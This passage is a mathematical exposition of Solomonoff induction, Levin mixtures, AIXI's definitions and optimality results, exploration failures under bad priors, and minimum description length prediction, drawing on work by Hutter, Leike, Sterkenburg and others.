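The code's length does not depend on p, so its factor comes out of the inner sum:

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · Σ_p 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The inner sum is now the probability that Tᵢ prints a string starting with x when its input is a series of coin flips. Writing λᵢ(x) for this probability gives

M(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−ℓ(I(i))) · λᵢ(x).

This weighted sum of semimeasures is a Levin mixture only if the weights add up to at most 1 and the λᵢ include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The first condition holds because a random tape can start with at most one of the codes.

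Levin proved this second fact, and *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2015) gives a construction. Given a semimeasure ν, the machine calculates rising approximations to ν(s) for every finite string s and assigns inputs to strings as it goes. When the approximation for s exceeds the total probability of the inputs assigned to s so far, the machine assigns more, taking them from the inputs that already print s without its last symbol and have no next symbol yet. It never reassigns an input, so it never retracts output. It has enough inputs to match ν in the limit because the values of ν for the two continuations of a string never add up to more than its value for the string.

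(The equality has one exception, the empty string. M gives it probability 1, but a mixture gives it less, since some semimeasures on the list do.)

Dominance follows from the last line of the proof. If ν is the distribution that machine Tⱼ produces, M(x) is at least 2^(−ℓ(I(j))) · ν(x). For example, if the coin machine's code is 20 bits long, M's total logarithmic loss never exceeds the coin's by more than 20 bits, however long the history is.

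### From a mixture back to a machine

Wood and colleagues also prove the converse, that every Levin mixture is the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine. To build the machine, they split each weight into powers of 1/2 and assign a code to each term. A weight of 0.4, for example, is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/64 and so on, and a program that approximates the weight from below can find such terms one after another. For each term 2^(−k) in the weight wᵢ of νᵢ, they reserve a code of length k for a machine that produces νᵢ. As long as the weights add up to at most 1, a standard theorem guarantees that there are always enough codes, none of which is the beginning of another. A random tape then starts with one of the codes for νᵢ with probability wᵢ, so the output has the distribution ξ.

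Sterkenburg found a gap in the original proof. Many different machines can produce the same semimeasure, so a list with a machine for every semimeasure may leave out some machines, and then the constructed machine might not be universal. He repairs the proof by taking any universal machine V. The semimeasure that V produces must be on the list, and V can serve as the machine for that entry. The new machine can then simulate every other machine through V.

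Together, the two proofs show that Solomonoff's construction and Levin's define the same class of priors. For every universal machine there are weights that give exactly the same prior, and for every choice of weights there is such a machine. The older result showed only that M and ξ are equal up to constants, meaning that each dominates the other. The constant could be one in a million, which would allow quite different predictions early on. If the machine and the weights are chosen independently, the two priors may still differ by a large constant factor.

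A prior can dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure without being one that a universal machine produces. For example, if only the first prediction of a universal mixture is changed, so that 0 and 1 each get exactly half, the result still dominates every such semimeasure. But no universal machine produces it, because some programs for such a machine stop before printing anything. Wood and colleagues show that after any string of n symbols, the programs that stop there hold at least a fraction c · 2^(−K(n)) of the weight, for some constant c > 0. They leave open whether priors produced by universal machines have any advantage for prediction, since the proof that universal induction converges uses only dominance.

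The coin that fills the input tape does not have to be fair. Sterkenburg proves that any computable source of random bits yields the same class of priors, provided it gives every code a positive probability and every single infinite sequence a probability of zero. For example, the coin could land on 1 nine times out of ten. Inputs of equal length could then have very different probabilities, and ten ones in a row would be far more likely than three zeros.

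This weakens Rathmanner and Hutter's argument for Occam's razor. They observe that M starts from indifference between programs of the same length and ends up favouring simple explanations, and they take this as a fundamental justification for the razor. Sterkenburg replies that the indifference comes from one particular way of describing the class, which a biased coin would describe equally well. He seems to be right. The weights in Levin's form are also less informative than they look. The mixture with weights 2^(−K(i)) is on Levin's list, so any universal mixture includes it as a component. Splitting that component into its parts shows that every universal mixture can be written with weights at least a constant times 2^(−K(i)). Hutter had argued that the weights 2^(−K(i)) are optimal, but Sterkenburg calls that optimality meaningless.

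### When programs cannot read fresh input

The equivalence fails if a predictor admits only programs that read a finite input and then print an infinite sequence without reading more. Each hypothesis is then a single computable sequence. Sterkenburg calls a sequence computable if some program returns the correct symbol at every position. Let D be a mixture of these sequences with positive weights that add up to 1.

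D does not dominate a fair coin. There are only countably many computable sequences, because there are only countably many programs. A fair coin matches the first n symbols of any given sequence with probability 2^(−n), so it produces each computable sequence with probability 0. Countably many zeros sum to 0, so the coin produces a computable sequence with probability 0, whereas D does so with probability 1.

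One can also see the failure in finite strings. Choose a small number ε and then enough sequences, say N of them, to hold all but ε of D's weight. At length n, these sequences cover at most N of the 2ⁿ possible strings. The remaining strings share a weight of at most ε, so for large n at least one of them, x, has

D(x) ≤ ε / (2ⁿ − N).

The coin gives x a probability of 2^(−n), so the ratio of D(x) to the coin's probability is at most ε / (1 − N/2ⁿ), which approaches ε as n grows. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, there is no positive constant c for which D(x) is always at least c times the coin's probability. The same is true for the 3/4 coin, and for any other source that gives each individual infinite sequence probability 0.

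Rathmanner and Hutter give an intuitive reason for the equivalence between programs and distributions. If you are 60% sure that a cat is behind the first of two doors and a dog is behind the second, and 40% sure of the reverse, you are combining two deterministic hypotheses into a probabilistic prediction. In the same way, they say, every stochastic environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. This is correct for a fixed number of observations, since n fair coin flips are an equal mixture of 2ⁿ strings. But an endless series of flips is a mixture of uncountably many sequences, most of which no program can compute from a finite input. M can include them because its input tape is infinite.

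D still predicts coin flips well on average. The following bound is a derivation from the definitions, not a result quoted from the literature. Let each program in D have a weight of at least 2^(−length), with programs written in a self-delimiting code. For any string x of length n, some program states the number n, lists the n symbols of x, prints them and then prints zeros for ever. Stating n takes K(n) bits, the list takes n bits, and the instructions take some constant number c, so

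D(x) ≥ 2^(−n − K(n) − c).

D's logarithmic loss on x is therefore at most n + K(n) + c bits. The true hypothesis, a fair coin, has a loss of n bits on n flips, so D's excess loss is at most K(n) + c. Up to an additive constant, K(n) is at most log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n. For a million flips, that is about 29 bits, compared with the fair coin's loss of a million bits.

The average excess per flip goes to zero, so the restriction barely matters for average loss. But the total excess grows without limit with probability 1, because D puts all its probability on the computable sequences, which a fair coin produces with probability 0. M's total excess stays below a constant. After any number of flips, D also assigns probability 1 to the rest of the sequence being computable. M avoids this problem because it merges strongly with every computable measure, as Leike proves in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement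 Learning*. Strong merging means that M's probabilities for all future events, including events that depend on the whole infinite continuation, converge to the true ones.

Removing only the programs that eventually stop printing weakens the mixture much less. Leike describes this variant, the *measure mixture*, and traces it to Péter Gács. The remaining programs may still read new input forever, and the mixture still dominates every computable measure.

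### How fast the predictions converge

Suppose that the true sequence x₁x₂x₃… is computable, and let Km be the length of the shortest program that prints it on U. Write M(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎) for the probability that M gives to the correct symbol at step t after seeing the earlier ones. Hutter gives the bound

Σₜ (1 − M(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · Km,

where the sum runs over all steps, without end.

If M gives the correct symbol probability a, the squared error (1 − a)² is at most −½ ln a, so the sum of squared errors is at most half the total logarithmic loss. M's probabilities at successive steps multiply to give its probability for the whole sequence, so the total loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The shortest program for the sequence, which is Km bits long, contributes 2^(−Km) to M at every length, so the total loss is at most Km · ln 2. For a sequence with a 100-bit program, the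 squared errors add up to at most 34.7 however long the sequence runs, so the probability of the correct symbol converges to 1.

The mistake bound for halving with unequal weights also applies to M. If M outputs the more probable symbol at each step, it makes at most 100 mistakes on a sequence with a 100-bit program, because the perfect predictor has a weight of at least 2^(−Km).

For a random source, M cannot become certain of the next symbol, and the right comparison is with the source's true probabilities. Let μ be a computable measure that generates binary symbols. In 1978 Solomonoff proved what Hutter calls his central result:

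Σₜ E[(M(0 | x₍<ₜ₎) − μ(0 | x₍<ₜ₎))²] ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant.

Here E is the average over histories that μ generates, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting description of μ. Dominance limits M's expected excess loss, measured in natural logarithms, to K(μ) · ln 2 plus a constant. The expected excess at each step is at least twice the squared difference between M's and μ's probabilities, which gives the factor of ½. If K(μ) is 100 bits, the expected sum of squared differences is at most 34.7 plus the constant. Ignoring the constant, M's probability differs from μ's by more than 0.1 at no more than about 3,470 steps on average.

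The bound on total squared error is therefore the same for a stochastic source and a deterministic one, about 0.35 for each bit of description. Deleting each program at its first mismatch does not make M learn a random source more slowly. Neither bound determines when the errors will occur. A source that behaves simply for a million steps and then changes has a longer description, so the theorem allows new errors after the change. Solomonoff makes this point about a system that has answered many questions about algebra and then has to answer questions about linguistics.

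The description lengths depend on the choice of U, and a strange machine can give a simple source a long description. Leike notes that Solomonoff induction succeeds in the long run even with terrible choices of U. Solomonoff regards the choice as an opportunity, since a researcher who expects certain concepts to be useful can give them short codes, which reduces the error.

### The forum debate about the two versions

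Online discussions of Solomonoff induction have repeatedly raised the question of whether the two versions are equivalent. The forum post *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction* objects that exact matching is too hard for a learner with limited resources, because it requires finding a program that reproduces all of a large amount of data. People get by with simple models that they know are wrong in places, and the post recommends a similar approach, which is to choose the hypothesis that makes the data most probable after adding random noise to account for whatever the model ignores.

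The post's author suspected that a random source could defeat the unlimited version, and proposed a bet on a fair coin that wins 1 point for heads and loses 1.000001 points for tails. The predictor should always refuse, but the author thought it might accept infinitely often. Solomonoff's bound implies that, with probability 1, it accepts only finitely many times. To accept, the predictor must give heads a probability above about 0.50000025, an error of at least 0.00000025, and the bound allows only finitely many errors of that size. The suspicion could still be right for a bet whose penalty shrinks over time, because the errors may keep shrinking without reaching zero.

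A reply in a separate thread, *An additional problem with Solomonoff induction*, briefly explains the equivalence. If the machine receives an endless supply of random bits, the first bits can encode a program that converts later bits into observations with the right probabilities.

The commenters on the first post also disagree about whether hypotheses grow when the data are random. A deterministic program has to contain every random outcome so far, so the shortest one that fits gets longer with each observation, whereas a program that describes a distribution can stay short. Both claims are true because "hypothesis" means something different in each. One participant suggests that a theory in physics corresponds to the shared beginning of many programs. On this view, quantum mechanics is a piece of code that turns the random bits after it into observations. The same participant doubts that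 there is a general way to tell where the code ends and the data begin, because a string of data can itself be a program.

Another commenter suggests making the weights of long programs fall faster than 2^(−length), so that the short probabilistic theories clearly beat the long programs that list past outcomes. The reply is that the winner might then be a short program that imitates Solomonoff induction for a limited number of steps. Such a program would predict that the world ends when its steps run out, and nobody could refute it until that moment passed.

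For a predictor with unlimited computing power, the two versions differ only in presentation. The probabilistic version is easier to work with because it separates how plausible a hypothesis was at the start from how well it has predicted since. It also makes it possible to compare two imperfect hypotheses before finding a good one.

With limited computing power, the difference between exact matching and probabilistic scoring is very large. Consider a simple pattern that reaches the learner through a sensor with a 5% error rate. After 1,000 readings, a program that reproduces them exactly needs about 286 bits to specify which readings were wrong. A search that tries programs in order of length would have to test roughly 2²⁸⁶ candidates before it found one. A search over distributions only has to find the pattern and the error rate, and the length of that description hardly depends on the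 number of readings. The hypotheses must calculate probabilities directly, though, because counting the inputs that print each history would again mean going through an exponentially large number of possibilities.

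## AIXI: two definitions and the basis of its optimality claims

At each step, AIXI finds the plan with the highest expected reward, averaged over all remaining hypotheses, takes the first action and then recalculates. Like Solomonoff's predictor, AIXI has two definitions, one with deterministic programs that must reproduce the history exactly and one with a mixture of stochastic environments. AIXI's behavior and what can be proved about it depend heavily on the prior but little on which definition is used. The prior matters because an agent gets no evidence about actions it never tries, and neither scoring rule can correct a wrong hypothesis without evidence.

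### The action rule in two forms

Call an observation together with its reward a *percept*, e. Each program in AIXI's hypothesis class receives the agent's actions one at a time and prints a percept after each, before it sees the next action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, calls such programs chronological. Let m be the last step the agent cares about. At step k, AIXI looks for the policy π that maximizes

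Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · R(π, q).

The sum runs over every program q that prints the past percepts e₁…eₖ₋₁ when it receives the past actions a₁…aₖ₋₁. R(π, q) is the total reward from step k to step m if π interacts with q. AIXI finds the policy with the largest sum among those that agree with the past actions, and takes that policy's next action.

This is exact matching, since a program that gets one percept wrong is permanently excluded from the sum. Hutter does not divide the sum by the total weight of the surviving programs, as a true average would, because that total is the same for every policy. On the small machine from the previous section, 283 tapes survive after 1101, of which 256 print a 1 next and 27 belong to the coin. Suppose the agent can take a sure reward of 0.2 or bet on a 0 for a reward of 1. The sure reward scores 283 × 0.2 = 56.6 and the bet scores 27 × 1/4 = 6.75. Dividing both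 by 283 gives expected rewards of 0.2 and about 0.024, so the sure reward still ranks higher.

The second definition starts from a mixture of stochastic environments:

ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

The double bar separates the percepts, which a hypothesis must predict, from the actions, which it receives as input. AIXI then chooses

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{a_m} Σ_{e_m} (rₖ + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m).

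The sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima pick the agent's best action. They alternate because the agent sees eₖ before it chooses aₖ₊₁.

According to Hutter, the two rules always select the same actions if ξ(e ‖ a) is the total weight of the programs that print e when they receive a. He also points out that a probability distribution over deterministic programs can mean either that the environment is really random or that it is deterministic and the agent does not know which program it is. The action rule is the same in both cases.

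### Equality up to a constant

For sequences without actions, Wood and colleagues proved that mixtures with freely chosen weights and sums over programs yield exactly the same class of priors. The published claims about the two definitions of ξ in the interactive case are weaker. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) calls them "equivalent, but not necessarily equal". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) claims equality only up to a constant factor.

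The exact result probably extends to actions, although the following derivation is a sketch and not a published theorem. Grouping programs by the machine they run works as before, because the actions are extra input. The harder step is Levin's construction, which builds a machine for every semimeasure by assigning random inputs to outputs. With actions, it must assign inputs separately for each possible next action. There are always enough inputs, because for each action, the semimeasure's values for the possible next percepts add up to no more than its value for the history so far.

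Two mixtures that are equal up to a constant factor can lead AIXI to choose different actions, because the ratio between them can vary across histories. Multiplying every score by the same factor would not change the choice. Suppose one mixture gives action A a 50% chance of a reward and action B a 40% chance, while another gives them 30% and 60%. All the corresponding probabilities are within a factor of two of each other, but an agent using the first mixture chooses A and one using the second chooses B.

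A factor-of-two difference in prior weights adds at most one bit to a predictor's logarithmic loss over the whole sequence. An agent's loss of reward has no similar bound, because one wrong action can cut the agent off from later rewards or from evidence that the action was wrong. Hutter's 2003 claim that AIXI depends only slightly on the choice of universal machine holds for its long-run predictions but turned out to be false for its actions.

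### When hypotheses also predict the actions

AIXI's hypotheses do not have to predict the agent's actions. A simpler design, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse under the name joint AIXI, applies Solomonoff's distribution to the whole history as one sequence, actions included. Its hypotheses therefore gain weight for predicting the agent's own behaviour. If one hypothesis correctly predicts ten binary actions with certainty and another gives each action a probability of 1/2, the first hypothesis's weight relative to the second grows by a factor of 1,024, even if it is no better at predicting percepts.

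The joint version's predictions differ from those of AIXI's action-conditional mixture by more than a constant factor. In an environment that returns each action as the next percept, the action-conditional mixture gives the correct percepts a probability of at least the environment's prior weight, whatever the actions are. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that the joint version gives to the correct percepts falls to 0, so the joint version does not dominate the action-conditional one. In the proof, an adversary chooses the actions, and the required sequence is not computable. Joint AIXI might never choose such actions itself, so nobody knows whether it would fail when acting on its own.

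Rescaling the joint distribution so that the probabilities of the next symbol add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. The probability of the correct next percept then converges to 1 for any sequence of actions, provided the environment keeps producing percepts. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to stochastic environments, but leave the question open. So if actions count as part of the data, a random environment may be harder to learn than a deterministic one, which is not the case for Solomonoff's predictor.

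### Bayes-optimality and Pareto optimality

AIXI is by definition *Bayes-optimal*, meaning that no policy has a higher expected reward under the mixture ξ. Hutter compares AIXI to the standard Bayesian solution for a row of slot machines with unknown odds, which assumes a prior over the odds, maximizes expected reward and is widely regarded as optimal. AIXI is Bayes-optimal both when its hypotheses are programs scored by exact matching and when they are stochastic environments scored probabilistically, because both methods apply Bayes' rule. An agent that deletes hypotheses with low but nonzero likelihood is generally not Bayes-optimal, because it no longer maximizes expected reward under ξ.

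Hutter also proposed ranking policies by intelligence, where one policy is at least as intelligent as another if its expected reward under ξ is at least as high after every history. AIXI comes first in this ranking, but only because AIXI and the ranking use the same ξ.

*Pareto optimality* seems more objective. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. AIXI has this property at the first step. A policy's value under ξ is the weighted sum of its values in the individual environments, so a policy that was never worse than AIXI and sometimes better would have a higher value under ξ, and AIXI would not be Bayes-optimal. The proof requires only that the prior weights be positive. It involves no history, so it does not depend on the scoring rule.

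Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including one that always takes the same action, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Take any two deterministic policies that behave differently in some environment, and let h be a history after which they first choose different actions. Some computable environment produces the percepts in h, then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action and 0 forever if it takes the second's. The first policy does better there, so the second cannot be at least as good in every environment. The environment constructed from h is deterministic, so the argument also applies to a class that contains only deterministic hypotheses.

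### Classes in which some policy succeeds

Hutter's third and most useful claim concerns self-optimizing policies. A policy is *self-optimizing* in a class of environments if, in each one, its average reward per step approaches the highest average that any policy could achieve there. Hutter showed that if a class has any self-optimizing policy, the Bayes-optimal agent for a mixture over that class is self-optimizing too.

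The argument uses a policy's *shortfall* in an environment, which is the best possible average reward over m steps minus the average reward the policy achieves. The Bayesian agent maximizes the weighted average of its rewards across environments, so the weighted average of its shortfalls is no larger than any other policy's. If some policy's shortfall goes to 0 in every environment as m grows, the Bayesian agent's weighted average shortfall does too. Shortfalls cannot be negative, so the agent's shortfall must then go to 0 in every environment with positive weight. For example, in an environment with prior weight 0.01, its shortfall is at most 100 times the weighted average.

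The guarantee covers bandits (slot machines with fixed but unknown odds), classification, repeated games and Markov decision processes in which the agent can always return to an earlier state. The scoring rule matters only because the true environment must have positive weight, and a class of fixed payout sequences gives a random slot machine none. The class must therefore contain stochastic hypotheses, or programs that keep reading random input, as Solomonoff's do. With such a class, exact matching over inputs and probabilistic scoring produce the same weights and the same guarantee.

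The theorem applies to an agent whose mixture covers only the class of environments in question, whereas AIXI's mixture covers every computable environment. Leike and Hutter show that without further assumptions about the universal machine, nobody can guarantee that AIXI succeeds in every bandit problem, or even in every sequence prediction task.

No policy is self-optimizing in the class of all computable environments. Hutter demonstrates this with two environments in which the first action determines every reward. In one, action 1 leads to "heaven", a reward of 1 at every step, and action 0 leads to "hell", a reward of 0 at every step. In the other, the outcomes are swapped. Whichever action a policy takes first, it receives no reward in one of the two environments.

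Another of Hutter's examples shows how much more slowly an agent may learn than a predictor. One of N possible actions always gives a reward of 1, and the others always give 0. With N = 1,024, each hypothesis takes about 10 bits to specify, and a predictor with 1,024 deterministic hypotheses makes at most 10 mistakes by following the majority. The agent may make 1,023 mistakes because each wrong action eliminates only the hypothesis that recommended it, so exact matching cannot halve the pool. Therefore, no useful bound on an agent's errors can depend only on the length of the environment's description.

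### Why AIXI stops exploring

A fairer test judges AIXI only by what is still possible from the history it has reached, so a fatal first action counts as a single mistake. In 2003 Hutter claimed that on this test AIXI's share of suboptimal decisions goes to zero in every relevant environment, though he said strange exceptions might exist. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal across all computable environments, even if only deterministic ones are considered.

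The failure comes from a lack of exploration. Leike and Hutter explain that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. Trying an unfamiliar action means giving up some reward now, and AIXI does this only if the expected benefit, averaged over its hypotheses, is larger than the reward it gives up. Once it calculates that the benefit is too small, it stops trying the action, and its estimate of the benefit may never change.

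In Lattimore and Hutter's environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives 0. Suppose AIXI tries "down" for the last time at step T. A second environment is identical except that "down" always gives 1 after step T. AIXI never tries "down" again there either, so its value stays 1/2 below the best possible at every later step, and it fails even the weak version of asymptotic optimality.

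As before, neither scoring rule can distinguish the two hypotheses. Adding noise to the reward for "up" would not help, since both hypotheses would predict the noise equally well. Some other agents achieve asymptotic optimality by exploring more than a Bayes-optimal agent would.

### A walk along six states

Sunehag and Hutter give an example small enough to calculate. Six states form a line, and the agent starts at the left end. At each step it moves one state left or right, or stays where it is if it tries to move past an end. The first state gives a reward of 0 and each of the next four gives −1. The last state gives +1 in one of two possible environments and −1 in the other. The agent does not know which environment it is in and can find out only by reaching the last state.

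Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, and scale all values so that a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1. Staying put is worth 0. If the last state gives +1, the agent pays for four steps and then collects the reward forever, which is worth

−(1 − γ⁴) + γ⁴ = 2γ⁴ − 1.

If the last state gives −1, the agent turns round and walks back, getting −1 at nine steps in total, for a value of −(1 − γ⁹). The table assumes each environment has a prior weight of 1/2.

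| γ | Walk if the end gives +1 | Walk if the end gives −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.31 | −0.61 | −0.15 |
| 0.93 | 0.50 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | −0.37 | 0.13 |

With γ = 0.9 the Bayesian agent never leaves the first state, although walking is the best policy if the end gives +1. It would walk only if that environment had more than about 66% of the weight. The weights never move from 50%, because both environments predict a reward of 0 in the first state and both are right. (Sunehag and Hutter's text names the environment with −1 at the end as the one in which walking is optimal. This appears to be a slip, since no state there gives more than the 0 the agent already has.)

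Adding a false hypothesis can also help. Suppose a third environment gives +10 in the last state, which makes the walk worth about 6.2 at γ = 0.9. If this environment has more than about 2.4% of the weight and the other two share the rest equally, the agent sets off. At the end of the line, one observation deletes every wrong hypothesis. The agent finds the true reward only because an overly optimistic hypothesis led it to make the walk.

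### Priors that lock in bad behaviour

Leike and Hutter construct universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly however long its lifetime. For any computable policy, such as one that always does nothing, the *dogmatic prior* gives a very high weight to the hypothesis that the first departure from the policy leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever.

The effect can be calculated for a simplified prior that gives 1% of the weight to an ordinary universal mixture ξ and 99% to a hypothesis ρ. While the agent follows the policy, ρ makes the same predictions as ξ, but after any departure it predicts hell. This prior is still a universal mixture, because every environment in ξ keeps a positive weight. Departing from the policy is worth at most 0.01, since rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ρ predicts zero reward there. AIXI therefore follows the policy for as long as it expects more than 0.01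 from doing so. During that time ρ and ξ give every percept the same probability, so their weights stay at 99% and 1% under either scoring rule.

The *indifference prior* makes every policy optimal for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. If there are two actions, 0 and 1, the universal machine reads m random bits before the rest of the program and flips the agent's k-th action if the k-th bit is 1. The program then receives a uniformly random series of actions whatever the agent does, so the agent expects the same rewards from every policy. Experience does not help, because past percepts can reveal only the bits already used, and the bits for future actions remain random.

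Both priors are artificial. Every program for the indifference machine is longer than m bits, and Leike and Hutter call the machine unnatural. The theorem no longer applies if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. The examples show that no guarantee can hold for every universal machine, but they do not show that AIXI would behave this way on an ordinary one. There is no agreed definition of a natural universal machine.

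Dependence on the prior also undermines attempts to measure intelligence with a universal prior. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by such a prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitable prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory. The value of Bayes-optimality depends on the prior, and an agent cannot rely on experience to correct a bad prior in a world where some mistakes are permanent.

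### Missing probability as death or as ignorance

AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so the probabilities they assign to the next percept may add up to less than 1. A predictor can ignore the missing probability or rescale the rest, but an agent has to assign a value to the missing probability, and that value can change what the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare two readings of the missing probability.

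On the usual reading, the missing probability is the chance that the interaction ends, meaning the agent dies and collects no more reward. For example, suppose action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each use of action 2 has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward at step t is weighted by 2⁻ᵗ. Always taking action 1 has value 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always takes action 2 receives its t-th reward with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so its value is 2 · (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. An agent that equates missing probability with death therefore prefers action 1.

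On the other reading, the hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and the agent does not know what comes next. The missing probability could belong to any continuation, so the semimeasure stands for a set of probability distributions. Wyeth and Hutter evaluate each policy by the worst distribution in the set, using the Choquet integral. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, which has the same value as death.

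In the example, however, the lowest possible reward is 1. A cautious agent therefore assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the predictions run out. This adds 2/3 to the value of always taking action 2, raising it to 4/3, so the agent now prefers action 2. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 would instead raise the value of always taking action 2 to 2.

The zero point of the reward scale also matters under the death reading. If every reward in the example were 3 lower, action 1 would give −2 and action 2 would give −1, so death would be better than either. Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on suicidal behaviour in agents whose rewards are all negative. They know of no strong argument that a program's failure to print more output tends to coincide with the agent's death. The ignorance reading has a technical advantage, since a program can approximate the resulting values from below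 whenever it can do so for the environment, the policy and the utility function. But they acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst, and suggest looking for a principled way to rescale the probabilities instead.

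## Agents that act on one hypothesis at a time

AIXI averages over every hypothesis that fits its history, so it hardly matters whether those hypotheses are deterministic programs or stochastic environments. It does matter for a learner that follows one hypothesis at a time, because a stochastic hypothesis is made up of a family of programs, each with only a tiny share of the family's weight. A learner that looks for the best single program can therefore miss the best family.

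The small machine from the section on Solomonoff induction can illustrate this. After a two-bit code, it simulates the 3/4 coin by reading two input bits for each symbol. Suppose we replace its repeating machine with one that copies its input to the output, one bit for each symbol. After 100 symbols, 75 of them ones, the copying machine has one matching program, which is 102 bits long. The coin's matching programs are 202 bits long, but there are 3⁷⁵ of them, and their total weight is about 2⁻⁸³, nearly 500,000 times that of the copying program. A predictor that averages over the matching programs gives a 1 a probability of almost exactly 3/4, while one that follows the shortest matching program gives it 1/2 and will keep doing so after more data of the same kind.

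### The shortest program that fits

A universal machine also has programs that compress the coin's output, so its shortest program does better than plain copying. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, studies a predictor that replaces Solomonoff's sum over programs with its largest term, 2^(−Km(x)), where Km(x) is the length of the shortest program whose output starts with x. It compares Km(x0) with Km(x1) and predicts the next symbol that needs the shorter program.

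On fair coin flips, the shortest program that matches the data grows as the data does. With probability 1 there is a constant c such that Solomonoff's prior M gives the first n flips a probability of at most c · 2⁻ⁿ, for every n. M sums the weights 2⁻ᴸ of all matching programs, where L is a program's length in bits, so the shortest one has at least n − log₂ c bits. It has at most n bits plus a constant, because the machine can copy the flips from its tape. A program of L bits therefore stops matching after at most L + log₂ c flips, and the predictor has to keep replacing its program forever.

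It also cannot express most probabilities. Program lengths are whole numbers, so the ratio of 2^(−Km(x1)) to 2^(−Km(x)) is always a power of 1/2. Rescaling the values for 0 and 1 to add up to 1 can give 1/2, 2/3, 4/5 and so on, but never 3/4.

Hutter proves that the predictor converges when the source is deterministic and computable. The probability it gives to the correct symbol approaches 1 quickly, although its values for the wrong symbols may shrink slowly. With a random source, neither its probabilities nor its losses converge in general to those of a predictor that knows the source. This happens even though 2^(−Km(x)) is extremely close to M(x), because predictions depend on the ratio between successive values. Even if two functions always stay within a factor of two of each other, their ratios can differ by that factor at every step. Hutter does not suggest that the method fails on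 sequences that occur in practice, and thinks minor extra assumptions might be enough to make it work.

### Paying for the model and the data separately

A *two-part code* scores a stochastic hypothesis ν by adding the bits needed to describe it to the bits needed to describe the data with its help:

log₂(1/w(ν)) + log₂(1/ν(x)).

The hypothesis with the smallest total also has the highest posterior weight, so this method scores hypotheses probabilistically and then selects one. It is usually called *minimum description length*, or MDL.

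Suppose a fair coin takes 5 bits to describe, and a coin that gives ones with probability 3/4 takes 20. If three quarters of the flips are ones, encoding each flip takes 1 bit under the fair coin and about 0.81 bits on average under the biased coin. After 40 flips, the model and data together take 45 bits with the fair coin and 52 with the biased one. The biased coin's total becomes the shorter one at about 80 flips, and after 1,000 it is 831 bits against 1,005. This happens because the encoded data keeps getting longer, while the description of the biased coin stays at 20 bits.

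Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, prove that, with probability 1, the winner eventually stops changing in certain classes of hypotheses. Every hypothesis must treat the symbols as independent, and every nonzero probability it assigns must be at least some fixed positive number. The proof covers a class of biased coins and fixed sequences. Outside such classes, the winner can alternate forever. In one of their examples, the true source is a fair coin, and with probability at least 3/4 the lead alternates forever between it and the only other hypothesis. This does little harm, because the two hypotheses' predictions become more and more alike.

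*Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) gives a stronger guarantee for any countable class that contains the true source. The probabilities that the model MDL selects assigns to all future events, including events that depend on the whole infinite future, converge to the true ones, so one well-chosen stochastic hypothesis is enough for prediction in the long run.

### The price of following one hypothesis

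However, the long run may be very long. Poland and Hutter compare the mixture with two ways of using MDL. The *static* method finds the best model for the history and uses that model's prediction. The *dynamic* method finds a new best model for each possible next symbol and compares these models' scores. The table gives bounds on the expected total squared error over all steps, where w is the prior weight of the true source.

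| Method | Bound | Bound for w = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 6.9 |
| Dynamic MDL, rescaled | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1,031 |
| Static MDL | 21/w | 21,504 |

For a source with a 20-bit description, the mixture's bound is about 14, while both MDL bounds are above a million.

Poland and Hutter show with a class of 1,024 deterministic hypotheses that the 1/w cannot be avoided. The true hypothesis predicts only ones, and each of the other 1,023 switches from ones to zeros at a different step. All have the same prior weight. At every step up to the 1,023rd, one of the hypotheses that still fit the data predicts a 0 and at least one predicts a 1. Dynamic MDL compares only the best hypothesis on each side. Because these have equal weight, it gives both symbols a probability of 1/2, and its squared errors add up to about 512. The mixture counts all the remaining hypotheses on each side,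 and its squared errors add up to about 1.3.

Every hypothesis here is deterministic, so the two scoring rules are identical. The whole difference therefore comes from ignoring the majority, as it did between enumeration and halving.

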